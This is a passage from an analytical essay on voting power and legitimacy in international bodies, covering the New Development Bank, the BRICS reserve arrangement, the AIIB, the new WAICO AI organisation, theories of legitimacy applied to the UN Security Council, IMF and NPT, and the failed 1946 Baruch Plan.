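The equality does not extend to newcomers. Votes are proportional to shares, but under the treaty the founders' combined votes may never fall below 55 per cent, no other member may hold more than 7 per cent, and non-borrowing members together may hold no more than 20 per cent. The founders hold 500,000 shares, so other countries could buy about 409,000 before the founders' portion of the votes fell to 55 per cent. Bangladesh, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt took fewer than 27,000 in all when they joined, which left each founder with 18.98 per cent of the votes.

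At those figures, the three newcomers could never change the result of an ordinary decision, which needs a simple majority, if every member voted. Any three founders had 57 per cent of the votes, while the other two founders and all the newcomers had 43. Luxembourg was once in the same position on the European Economic Community's council. The newcomers will stay in it until they together hold more shares than one founder does. Algeria joined in 2025, and the bank admitted Colombia and Uzbekistan the same year, but their stakes are small as well.

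### The reserve arrangement and its tie to the IMF

The same five countries signed the Contingent Reserve Arrangement in 2014, on the same day as the NDB's treaty, but this time they did not give each member an equal vote. They promised to lend foreign currency to any member that runs short, as the IMF does. Each country keeps its money in its own reserves until another member needs it.

| Member | Commitment ($bn) | Most it can borrow ($bn) | Of which without an IMF programme ($bn) | Votes (%) |
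|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 41 | 20.5 | 6.15 | 39.95 |
| Brazil, India and Russia, each | 18 | 18 | 5.4 | 18.10 |
| South Africa | 5 | 10 | 3 | 5.75 |

The members share 5 per cent of the votes equally and the rest in proportion to their commitments. Changes to the arrangement itself require consensus, so each member can veto them. When a member asks for a loan, the others decide by a majority of their weighted votes.

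If India asks for a loan, the four lenders hold 81.9 voting points, and approval requires more than 40.95. China has 39.95, so it cannot approve the loan alone, but it can with any other lender, even South Africa. The other three can approve it over China's objection if they all agree. China's Shapley-Shubik index is therefore one half, and Brazil, Russia and South Africa have a sixth each, although South Africa has less than a third of Brazil's votes.

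A country can borrow only 30 per cent of its maximum without an IMF programme. To borrow the rest, it must have a programme and be meeting its conditions. So five governments that wanted to depend less on the IMF left it to judge most of their lending to one another. They had reason to do this as lenders, because the IMF has the staff to set and check conditions, and a creditor may find it easier to let someone else tell a friendly government to cut its budget.

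An older Asian pool also ties votes to contributions. AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026) lists China and Japan with 28.41 per cent of the votes each, but China matches Japan only because its total includes Hong Kong's 2.98 per cent. China accepted parity with Japan, another large creditor, and kept the weighting for the other members.

The BRICS arrangement made no loans in its first ten years. When the pandemic hit in 2020, South Africa borrowed $4.3 billion from the IMF's emergency facility, more than the $3 billion it could have borrowed from the BRICS arrangement without an IMF programme. How the arrangement's voting rules would work in a crisis can therefore still only be calculated from the rules themselves.

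### What the two banks have done with their money

Researchers have studied the politics of lending much less at the new banks than at the IMF, partly because both banks began lending only in 2016. They know more about China's own loans. Dreher, Andreas Fuchs and colleagues found in 2018 that Chinese grants and cheap loans to African countries followed foreign policy, including whether a government recognised Taiwan, while loans on commercial terms followed economic interests more closely. The AIIB may lend differently, since other governments hold nearly three quarters of its votes.

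Some of the AIIB's decisions are hard to explain as Chinese foreign policy. India is the bank's largest borrower. On 17 June 2020, two days after Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in a border clash, the bank approved a $750 million loan to India. China could not have blocked the loan with its votes alone, so the approval may reflect the limits of China's formal power as much as its restraint.

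A clearer case came in March 2022, when both banks suspended new business in Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia was the AIIB's third-largest shareholder and had as many votes as each of the other founders at the NDB. But both banks raise money by selling bonds, many of them in dollars, and could not risk losing the buyers. Bondholders have no votes in either bank, but they probably influenced this decision more than Russia did.

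Jing Qian, James Vreeland and Jianzhi Zhao looked instead at the AIIB's effect on the World Bank. In a 2023 article, they found that developing countries that had joined the AIIB as founders went on to start about a fifth fewer World Bank infrastructure projects. The finding supports Lipscy's view that there is real competition in development lending, but it doesn't show whether the borrowers or the World Bank pulled back.

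The evidence on whether equal voting has held the NDB back is mixed. The bank has attracted fewer members than the AIIB, but by mid-2025 it had approved more loans for each dollar of subscribed capital. It had approved about $40 billion, compared with about $60 billion at the AIIB, which has nearly twice the capital.

Equal shares limit a bank's size to what the founder with the smallest economy can afford. South Africa's $10 billion was between 2 and 3 per cent of its annual output, while the same sum was a negligible share of China's. If the founders want to stay equal, South Africa's budget limits every increase. Chris Humphrey, who studies development banks, argued in 2015 that the NDB would also face higher borrowing costs because all its founders were borrowing countries, and bond buyers put more trust in a bank that rich countries back. The AIIB has the top credit rating from all the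 major agencies, and Standard & Poor's has rated the NDB one step lower. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from equal votes, because there are only two banks to compare and Russian membership weighs more heavily on the NDB.

### One state, one vote at the new AI organisation

Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier. According to Magliveras, a professor of international law, the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it tasks such as training, matching suppliers with users and aligning technical standards. Any state may join. A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out.

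The Council can meet if two thirds of its members attend. It must try for consensus, but if "every effort" fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all of them vote, 14 must vote in favour. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 votes to 7 is only 65 per cent. Thirteen would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because abstentions do not count as voting. If all 38 founding members join, the quorum will be 26 and the winning vote 18. In either case, slightly less than half the membership can bind the organisation, and no member has a veto once consensus has failed.

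Dues do not affect votes. The Council will base its scale of dues on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts its members into ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also take members' wealth into account. WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves.

Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to China's official news agency (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), making China the first country to do so. The Russian government accepted it on 18 November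 and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Sputnik, *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定*, 2026).

The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect and has two. With three members, the quorum would be two, so China and Russia could meet without the third member. They could also outvote it, since two of three votes would meet the two-thirds threshold. Magliveras warns that a single vote could carry a decision, but this is less likely because the other member present would have to abstain. An early Council could settle the rules of procedure, the finances and the scale of dues before most signatories had a vote. Using that power would be unwise, because states that have signed but not ratified can still decline to join.

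### What equal votes leave out

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". WAICO's voting rule fits that principle, but its resources do not, because its headquarters is in Shanghai and most of what members hope to gain would come from China. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Central European think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová lists Xi Jinping's offers of training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. She thinks Chinese norms may spread more through the models and equipment that members adopt than through WAICO's documents.

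Members want those things. Vladimir Pertsov, a senior Belarusian official, said in November that his country would be glad to use the centres to train staff and jointly develop standards, according to BelTA's *Pertsov* (2026). But a government that relies on Chinese models and training is in a weak bargaining position, because it would fare badly if it and China failed to agree. Even if members outvoted China on a resolution, they would have no way to make China supply anything.

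How far this will go is uncertain. WAICO had not settled its leadership by August, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* leaves open whether it will bring real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Many of China's best models are free to download, and a member that has a copy can keep running it after a quarrel. This gives China less leverage than a supplier that can cut off access, though members may still depend on China for later versions and the computers to run them.

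### Is the objection to weighting, or to their place in it?

One reading of these four bodies is that rising powers dislike their position in the old weighting but don't object to weighting itself. The AIIB is the most direct evidence for this, since China wrote the first draft of the bank's rules and ended up with a veto like the American one. In the reserve arrangement, China took two fifths of the votes. India's demand for a permanent Security Council seat with a veto also suggests this reading, since it would give India the same privilege as the current permanent members and leave theirs in place.

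The NDB's founders have equal votes even though the bank has $50 billion of subscribed capital. This contradicts the other reading, that these governments favour equality except where money is at stake, although WAICO fits it. The NDB's founders also guaranteed themselves a permanent majority over later members, so the bank is not egalitarian. Hongying Wang, a political scientist who compared the two banks in 2019, called China's approach to financial governance ambiguous.

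The evidence looks less ambiguous if each institution's voting rule is treated as the result of a separate bargain. China needed India to found a BRICS bank, and India would not accept a junior position. The AIIB could open without any particular partner, as it did without Japan and the United States, so China could offer terms and let others decide whether to join. China wanted as many members as possible for WAICO, and it gave up little by offering them equal votes because the organisation can neither spend large sums nor compel anyone.

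Western governments also weight votes in their international lenders and treat states as equals in most bodies that discuss and advise, so the difference between the AIIB and WAICO may reflect what the two bodies do more than who founded them. WAICO does not control anything its members need, such as computing power or access to the most capable models. China's acceptance of a single vote there is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept in a body that controlled such resources.

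## Can an institution built on unequal power be legitimate?

A government can think the Security Council's voting rules are unfair and still accept that the Council's sanctions bind it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) explains why these views are consistent. If an institution has normative legitimacy, meaning the right to make rules, its members have a reason to follow a rule because the institution issued it, whatever they think of the rule itself.

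Justice is a higher standard than legitimacy, and Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons not to demand it of institutions. Governments disagree so deeply about global justice that few institutions would survive if each government supported only those it considered just. Even if governments agreed, progress towards justice depends on working institutions, so refusing to support imperfect ones would be self-defeating. On this view, an unjust institution can be legitimate, but an extremely unjust one cannot.

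### What a signature is worth

The traditional answer in international law is that states are bound by what they have agreed to. Every member of the UN, the IMF and the Non-Proliferation Treaty chose to join, so by that test all three are legitimate.

Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, defends a more demanding version. States are still the main way ordinary people can hold power to account, so people's say in international rules has to come through their governments' consent. But that consent carries full weight only if the government represents its people and the negotiations were fair, meaning free of force, fraud, and the pressure that comes from very unequal economic or military power.

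Suppose a bystander could save a drowning swimmer with little effort or risk but demands a very high price, and the swimmer promises to pay. Christiano thinks this promise creates little obligation, because the bystander had a duty to help anyway. Many unequal bargains are less clear-cut, because the stronger party may have breached no duty and only be negotiating under unfair background conditions. Christiano holds that such conditions can also reduce an institution's legitimacy, but does not say by how much.

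The founding of the World Trade Organization shows that equal votes do not guarantee fair negotiations. Members of the GATT, the earlier trade agreement, decided by consensus, so each had a veto. Many developing countries opposed new rules on patents and services. The United States and the European Community, which together produced about half of world output, planned to leave the GATT and start a new agreement that included these rules. Developing countries that stayed behind would have lost the gains of more than forty years of trade talks, so they signed. They were better off than they would have been with no agreement, but most of the benefits went to rich countries.

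The small states at San Francisco were in a similar position, since the great powers could have formed an alliance without them. The 142 states that have joined the UN since 1945 had no part in negotiating the veto. On Christiano's account, their signatures carry some weight but do not settle whether the veto is legitimate.

A country that asks the IMF for a rescue looks more like the swimmer. But the comparison holds only if the lenders had a duty to help on easier terms, and the Fund usually charges a country in crisis less than private lenders would. Many parties' consent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is less doubtful, because each gained from its neighbours' promise not to build nuclear weapons.

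Some states signed that treaty under pressure from the superpowers. Under Christiano's theory, not all of this pressure would be wrong. He argues that every state has a moral duty to help pursue certain aims, including international security. A state may refuse a particular treaty if it can offer a reasonable explanation, such as a better way to reach the same goal. If it refuses only to benefit from other states' efforts without contributing, those states may press it to cooperate. The same reasoning counts against a nuclear state that relies on others' restraint while neglecting its own promise to disarm.

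Buchanan and Keohane doubt that consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. A government that violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on to an institution, and a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining. They also reject requiring every state's consent as a way to protect weak states, since that would give tyrannies a veto. In their view, weak states usually have less to fear from strong states that dominate an institution than from strong states acting outside it. This argument supports the case for the Security Council only to the extent that membership restrains strong states. Russia has used force in Ukraine, and the United States in Iran, without the Council's approval, and both have kept their privileges inside it.

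### Rawls on threat advantage

Even a voluntary bargain may have unjust terms. Rawls (1999) writes in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". People adopt principles of justice to settle their claims without force or cunning, so the principles must rank claims by something other than each person's ability to intimidate the rest.

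Rawls's example comes from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who in 1955 used bargaining theory to divide playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have neither play. Matthew can therefore threaten to play whether or not Luke does, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls points out that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, the method would let him play as often as he liked.

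According to Rawls, a fair division has to begin from a morally acceptable situation, not from whatever the parties could do to each other. He notes that the economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to Nash's solution. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls adds that political power and wealth are no better as a basis for political justice (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*).

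Of the three institutions, the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this description most closely, because a state's class depends on whether it had exploded a nuclear device by a certain date. The veto also reflects military strength, or the strength the founders expected France and China to regain. IMF votes depend on contributions, which at least serve other members, though how much a country can contribute depends on its wealth.

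Philosophers in the tradition from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier see more merit in bargaining. They understand morality as a set of rules that benefits everyone who accepts it, so the rules must offer the strong more than they could get alone. But Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) excludes from a party's starting point in the bargain anything it gained by making others worse off.

In the earlier example of two parties dividing 100, A received 70 when it could get 40 alone, and 80 when it could also leave B at minus 20. Gauthier's condition would allow something like the 70 but not the extra 10. Among states, it would let a country benefit from its productive economy but not from its power to bomb or bankrupt the others.

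Rawls's remark concerns justice in the basic principles of a single society. An international body whose rules reflect threat advantage could therefore be unjust by his standard and still meet Buchanan and Keohane's lower standard for legitimacy.

### Better than the alternatives?

Buchanan and Keohane presume that a legitimate institution has the continuing consent of democratic states, and add four tests. The institution must not persist in serious violations of human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. Its conduct should match its stated procedures and goals, which they call integrity. Outsiders should be able to get the information they need to criticise it and press for changes, even to its goals. An institution that fails one test may still be legitimate if it does well on others and the alternatives are bad. The table applies the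 tests to the record so far.

| Test | Security Council veto | IMF weighted votes | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | The veto can block action against abuses; the Council's own terrorist blacklists have raised complaints about fair hearings | Some programmes may have increased poverty, but the evidence is disputed | Inspections and export controls violate no basic right, but the treaty tolerates five arsenals |
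| Benefit | Better than no Council, probably worse than one with a narrower veto | Few others can lend so much so quickly | Probably slowed the spread of weapons |
| Integrity | Poor when vetoes block action on mass atrocities | Weakened by easier terms for useful countries | Weakened by slow disarmament |
| Criticism and revision | Public debates, private bargaining, five vetoes over amendment | Publishes critical reviews, but the United States can block major changes | Regular review, but the nuclear states can block amendment |

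The Council's failure to stop an atrocity does not automatically count as a violation of human rights. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means to help. But they argue that it counts against the Council's integrity if its decision-making makes it incapable of stopping large-scale abuses, which is now one of its declared goals. They make a similar point about the IMF, citing Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the Fund relaxed enforcement for countries with powerful patrons.

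The best defence of unequal institutions is that the feasible alternatives are worse. In 1945 the choice was between a UN Security Council with vetoes and one without the great powers, which would have been much less useful. Today a narrower veto would be possible if the five permanent members agreed to it. They could say that it is not feasible because they will not agree, but then they would be using their own refusal to give up a privilege to justify keeping it.

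Buchanan and Keohane offer a partial answer. If an institution could become much more effective but its leaders repeatedly choose not to make it so, they may be incompetent or not serious about its purpose. On this view, the veto's defenders can cite the great powers' refusal to give it up only if those powers would really leave without it. The Soviet Union's acceptance of limits on the veto in 1945 suggests that some refusals are bargaining positions.

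Secrecy makes these tests harder to apply. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The IMF does fairly well on openness, since it published a review admitting how badly it had misjudged the Greek economy. The nuclear states did worse in 2026, when they moved discussion of their arsenals into a private session.

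Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that states might have to reaffirm an institution's founding treaty periodically. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had such an opportunity in 1995, but they used it to make the treaty permanent.

### Counting people instead of states

The usual egalitarian alternative to weighted votes is one vote for each state, but this is not neutral either. India has more than 1.4 billion people, according to CIVICUS's *UN Security Council*, and Tuvalu has about 10,000. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, so a person in Tuvalu has about 140,000 times as much representation as a person in India.

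IMF votes reduce that gap. India has at least 80 times as many votes as Tuvalu, although a person in Tuvalu still has well over a thousand times as much representation as a person in India. But the IMF's rule widens the gap between other pairs of countries. The United States has about 340 million people, so an American has about four times as much representation as an Indian in the General Assembly, but about 26 times as much at the IMF. Both rules represent people unequally, but they favour different people.

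Votes in proportion to population would not give everyone equal influence either. In 1946 the mathematician Lionel Penrose considered how likely one citizen is to decide a national vote if every citizen is equally likely to vote either way. In a country of n voters, the chance is roughly proportional to 1/√n. To give every citizen the same influence over an international decision, a country's voting power should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population. India would then need about 370 times Tuvalu's voting power, whereas it would have the same number of votes as Tuvalu if each country had one, and about 140,000 times as many if votes were proportional to population.

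Equal influence may not be right when a decision affects some people far more than others. Christiano argues that power should follow people's stakes, meaning how much a decision could affect their legitimate interests. Other things being equal, a larger population has more at stake. In bargaining, however, the party that needs an agreement least can refuse it most easily, so those with the least at stake often have the most power.

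Christiano's discussion of wealth applies directly to the IMF. Wealth alone does not justify giving a country more power, even if an economic agreement looks like a joint investment in which those who put in more money get more say. The same sum matters more to a poor country, where it may decide whether children can go to primary school. Borrowers have the strongest claim under this standard, though lenders also have a stake in getting their money back. The principle supports a large shift of IMF votes towards populous and vulnerable countries, but gives no formula for how large.

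The same standard would give non-nuclear states more say over nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war would kill their citizens too. This standard counts most heavily against the Security Council's veto, because the five permanent members have about a quarter of the world's people and the countries where the Council might act have no special say.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that if power should follow stakes, then an assembly that gives equal votes to parties with unequal stakes makes illegitimate law. Christiano's preferred system partly avoids this problem by letting states decide whether to join an agreement.

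If governments cast the population-weighted votes, China's government would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who cannot remove it from office, which would strengthen the government more than the people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the parties and associations that make national democracies work barely exist at the global level. Christiano also objects to simple majorities across borders. If China and Vietnam decided joint rules by a majority of their combined populations, Vietnam could lose control of its own laws.

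In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that AI governance should be judged by its procedures as well as by whether it prevents harm and produces benefits. They hold that global governance of AI needs at least a minimum of democracy to be legitimate. On this view, a few powerful states could run a joint AI body safely and still lack the right to do so. Buchanan and Keohane's standard would give a good safety record more weight, especially if no more democratic body were feasible, but it would also require outsiders to have enough information to check that record.

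### Special powers and special duties

Another defence of unequal power is that those with special powers also carry special burdens. Christiano accepts that an unequal division of power may be justified if it helps the whole international community make good decisions. Article 24 of the UN Charter also supports this defence, because in it members give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf.

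*Power, Procedures and Periphery* describes two ways to understand this arrangement. The political scientist Ian Hurd calls the Council a "legalized hegemony", in which law formalizes the dominance of the strong. The lawyer Devika Hovell regards it as a fiduciary, which must use its power for the benefit of others. If Hovell is right, a permanent member that uses its veto only to protect itself or an ally misuses that power.

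The permanent members' record is hard to reconcile with that role. Britain and France have stopped using the veto, but Russia invaded a neighbour and blocked the Council's response. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Council held an emergency meeting but passed no resolution, according to CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups that campaigns for reform. The Council passed 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991. It took no substantive action that year on a coup in Guinea-Bissau or a border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand, which suggests that the low total was not simply a result of having less to do.

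The largest IMF members have come closer to meeting their duties, because they have supplied most of the money on which their votes are based. They have done less well on impartiality, since there is evidence that politically useful countries get easier loan terms. The nuclear states have mostly kept their promise not to spread nuclear weapons to other countries, but have done much less to disarm.

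No court can take away a permanent member's veto the way it can remove a trustee who breaks a trust. Some lawyers would start with the duties that are already law. Trahan (2023), in *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly*, urges states to use the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement more often. Unless such duties can be enforced, the argument from special burdens explains why someone might deserve more power but gives little reason to trust that they will use it as promised.

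### What governments and publics believe

Speeches in the UN General Assembly provide some evidence of how legitimate governments consider the Security Council. In *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, Binder and Heupel (2015) studied the debates on the Council's annual report every third year from 1991 to 2009. On average, 43 states took part in each debate, and 117 took part in at least one. Binder and Heupel coded 1,531 statements that judged the Council's legal conduct, procedures or performance. To keep long speeches from dominating, they counted at most one positive and one negative judgement per speaker on each of twelve topics.

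Of these statements, 73 per cent were negative. Procedures accounted for 65 per cent of the criticism, performance for 24 per cent, and the Council's respect for its legal limits for 11 per cent. These are the five topics that came up most often:

| Topic | Negative | Positive | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 229 | 159 | 59% |
| Participation in decisions | 212 | 14 | 94% |
| Fulfilling its mandate | 209 | 129 | 62% |
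| Accountability | 175 | 73 | 71% |
| Great-power dominance, including the veto | 115 | 6 | 95% |

Only a tenth of all criticism was about great-power dominance, but this may not mean that governments care more about secrecy than about the veto. They also often praised the Council for becoming more open, while hardly any praised great-power dominance. Better working methods may improve governments' opinion of the Council without making its inequality more acceptable to them.

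Democracies, rich countries and states serving on the Council were less critical than others, while states subject to its sanctions or to peacekeeping forces with a mandate to use force were more critical. The positive share rose from 22 per cent in 1991 to 36 per cent in 2003, then fell to 19 per cent in 2006. Binder and Heupel conclude that the Council has a legitimacy deficit but retains rudimentary support. The deficit may be smaller than the figures suggest, because diplomats use such debates to complain and satisfied states may not speak. Many undemocratic governments also called for fairer procedures, probably because they wanted more influence.

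The public may judge legitimacy differently from governments. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg report a survey experiment in four countries. They varied what respondents read about how international bodies made decisions and what those bodies achieved, then asked how much confidence respondents had in them. Both procedures and results affected confidence. A wider range of qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security or climate bodies. Good results might therefore offset some of the public confidence lost through unfair procedures, but the experiment tested broad qualities such as democracy, expertise and fairness, so it cannot show how much a veto reduces confidence.

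Governments were still complaining about unequal representation at the UN General Assembly's annual General Debate in September 2026. *Reform, or Lose Trust* (2026), a report by the UN's news service published on allAfrica, quotes Kenya's complaint that the equality proclaimed in the Assembly "ends at the doors of the Security Council". Guyana wanted permanent seats for Africa and for Latin America and the Caribbean, and Spain wanted to abolish the veto. Russia supported more seats for developing regions as long as reform did not erode the permanent members' prerogatives.

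Other speakers focused more on results and consistency. Hungary said the UN must earn trust rather than demand it, and several delegations complained that states apply international law selectively. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said people outside were asking whether the UN works. These speeches show which arguments governments wanted to make in public, but because a news report selected them, they can't show how common each view was.

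Governments' beliefs matter because the Council relies on governments to carry out its decisions. Binder and Heupel explain in a later study that the Council has no means of its own to enforce sanctions or deploy peacekeepers. But governments can think an institution unfair without being able to change it. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan tried to shame the other members into supporting their bid for permanent seats by appealing to principles those members claimed to share. Binder and Heupel found in *Rising Powers, UN Security Council Reform, and the Failure of Rhetorical Coercion* that the appeal persuaded neither the permanent members nor the wider membership.

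## What happened when states tried to own or control a new technology jointly?

The Security Council, the IMF and the Non-Proliferation Treaty regulate armies, money and weapons that remain under national control. Twice in the early Cold War, governments went further and tried to put a new technology itself under an international body. The United States led in both technologies. Its plan for atomic energy failed in 1946, while its plan for communications satellites produced Intelsat, which member countries owned jointly from 1964 to 2001.

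### An international owner for atomic energy

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's eleven members and Canada, to propose how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency, to help prepare its position. The consultants included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

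*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, completed in March 1946, rejected a ban on atomic weapons backed only by inspectors, because the same reactor can produce power for a city and plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with its plant, and rival governments would have good reason to hide their intentions. The report proposed giving all the dangerous work to an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any mine that a government opened would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

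The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. States could do other research and run safer power reactors under licence. The consultants wanted the Authority to develop the technology as well as police it, since a mere police force would soon know too little to recognise new dangers. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty later left such plants in national hands and relied on inspecting them.)

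The line between safe and dangerous work depended partly on "denaturing", a process that was supposed to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs. Denaturing does not work as the consultants hoped, so the Authority would have had to control more of the industry than they expected.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that no international guard could stop a country from seizing a plant within its borders. It therefore proposes to spread plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert everyone else, and its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The government would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war.

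### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). He kept the Authority but left more of the mining to private industry. His largest change concerned punishment, because the original plan, as Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it, had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties.

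Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946, in the speech reproduced as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He argued that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, which left little time for debate in the Security Council.

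The five permanent members would have kept their vetoes on everything else. The exception formally applied to all five equally, but the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could usually count on a majority in the Council.

### Who would go first

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal five days later. States would agree never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would work out how to check compliance. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko added in July that the Council could also impose sanctions, but said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

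The two plans put the steps in opposite orders, so each side's losses depended on when the arrangement broke down.

| Order of steps | If it failed after the first step, the United States would have | If it failed after the first step, the Soviet Union would have |
|---|---|---|
| American: survey raw materials first, give up bombs last | Its bombs and plants, and new information about Soviet uranium | No bomb, and fewer secrets |
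| Soviet: destroy bombs first, settle control afterwards | Its plants and expertise, but no bombs | A secret bomb programme that nobody had inspected |

The consultants had told their own government that the American order of steps was an advantage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could abandon the process partway through without losing much. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to show both at once. Baruch was just as unwilling to go first. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *United States' Stand* (1946), he said in October, "Are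 we to be the only ones to disarm? That way is suicide."

The U.N. commission adopted the Baruch Plan for atomic energy by 10 votes to 0 on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the matter back for further work in March 1947, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

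### Why the plan failed

The veto clause was probably not decisive, though it received the most attention. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch had misjudged its importance. If a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a Council vote could neither make them fight nor stop them. The commission acknowledged in the text it adopted that a grave violation might justify self-defence, which needs no vote.

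Dropping the clause would also have left the Soviet Union's other objections in place. Gromyko rejected international ownership as interference in states' internal affairs, and his government would not accept foreign inspectors travelling freely in the country. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. The clause still did some harm, because it reopened a term on which Moscow had joined the United Nations only a year earlier, and because Baruch had stressed it so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it.

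The American monopoly and Soviet secrecy were more serious obstacles, and each made the other worse. Washington wanted enough access to be sure nobody was building a bomb in secret. Moscow feared that such access would show the Americans what to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have satisfied one government without alarming the other.

Both governments also expected to do well without an agreement. American forces were shrinking quickly after the war, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated three or four. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and believed he could catch up.

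Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two governments were dividing 100, and that the United States expected 70 without a deal and the Soviet Union expected 45. No division could satisfy both, because their expectations add up to 115. A more accurate American forecast might have lowered the 70, since Bush and Conant turned out to be right, but it would not have changed Stalin's decision to build a bomb.

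Espionage made agreement harder in two ways. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 increased American distrust, although historians disagree about how much it affected policy. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, had also given Moscow some of the information it might otherwise have hoped to gain from cooperation.

Neither government seems to have negotiated with much hope of success. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, describes "a debate in name only" in which neither side was inclined to move. That slightly overstates it, because in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and on the day of the vote Gromyko agreed that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority. But documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's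 *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest these concessions were tactical. Skobel'tsyn had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

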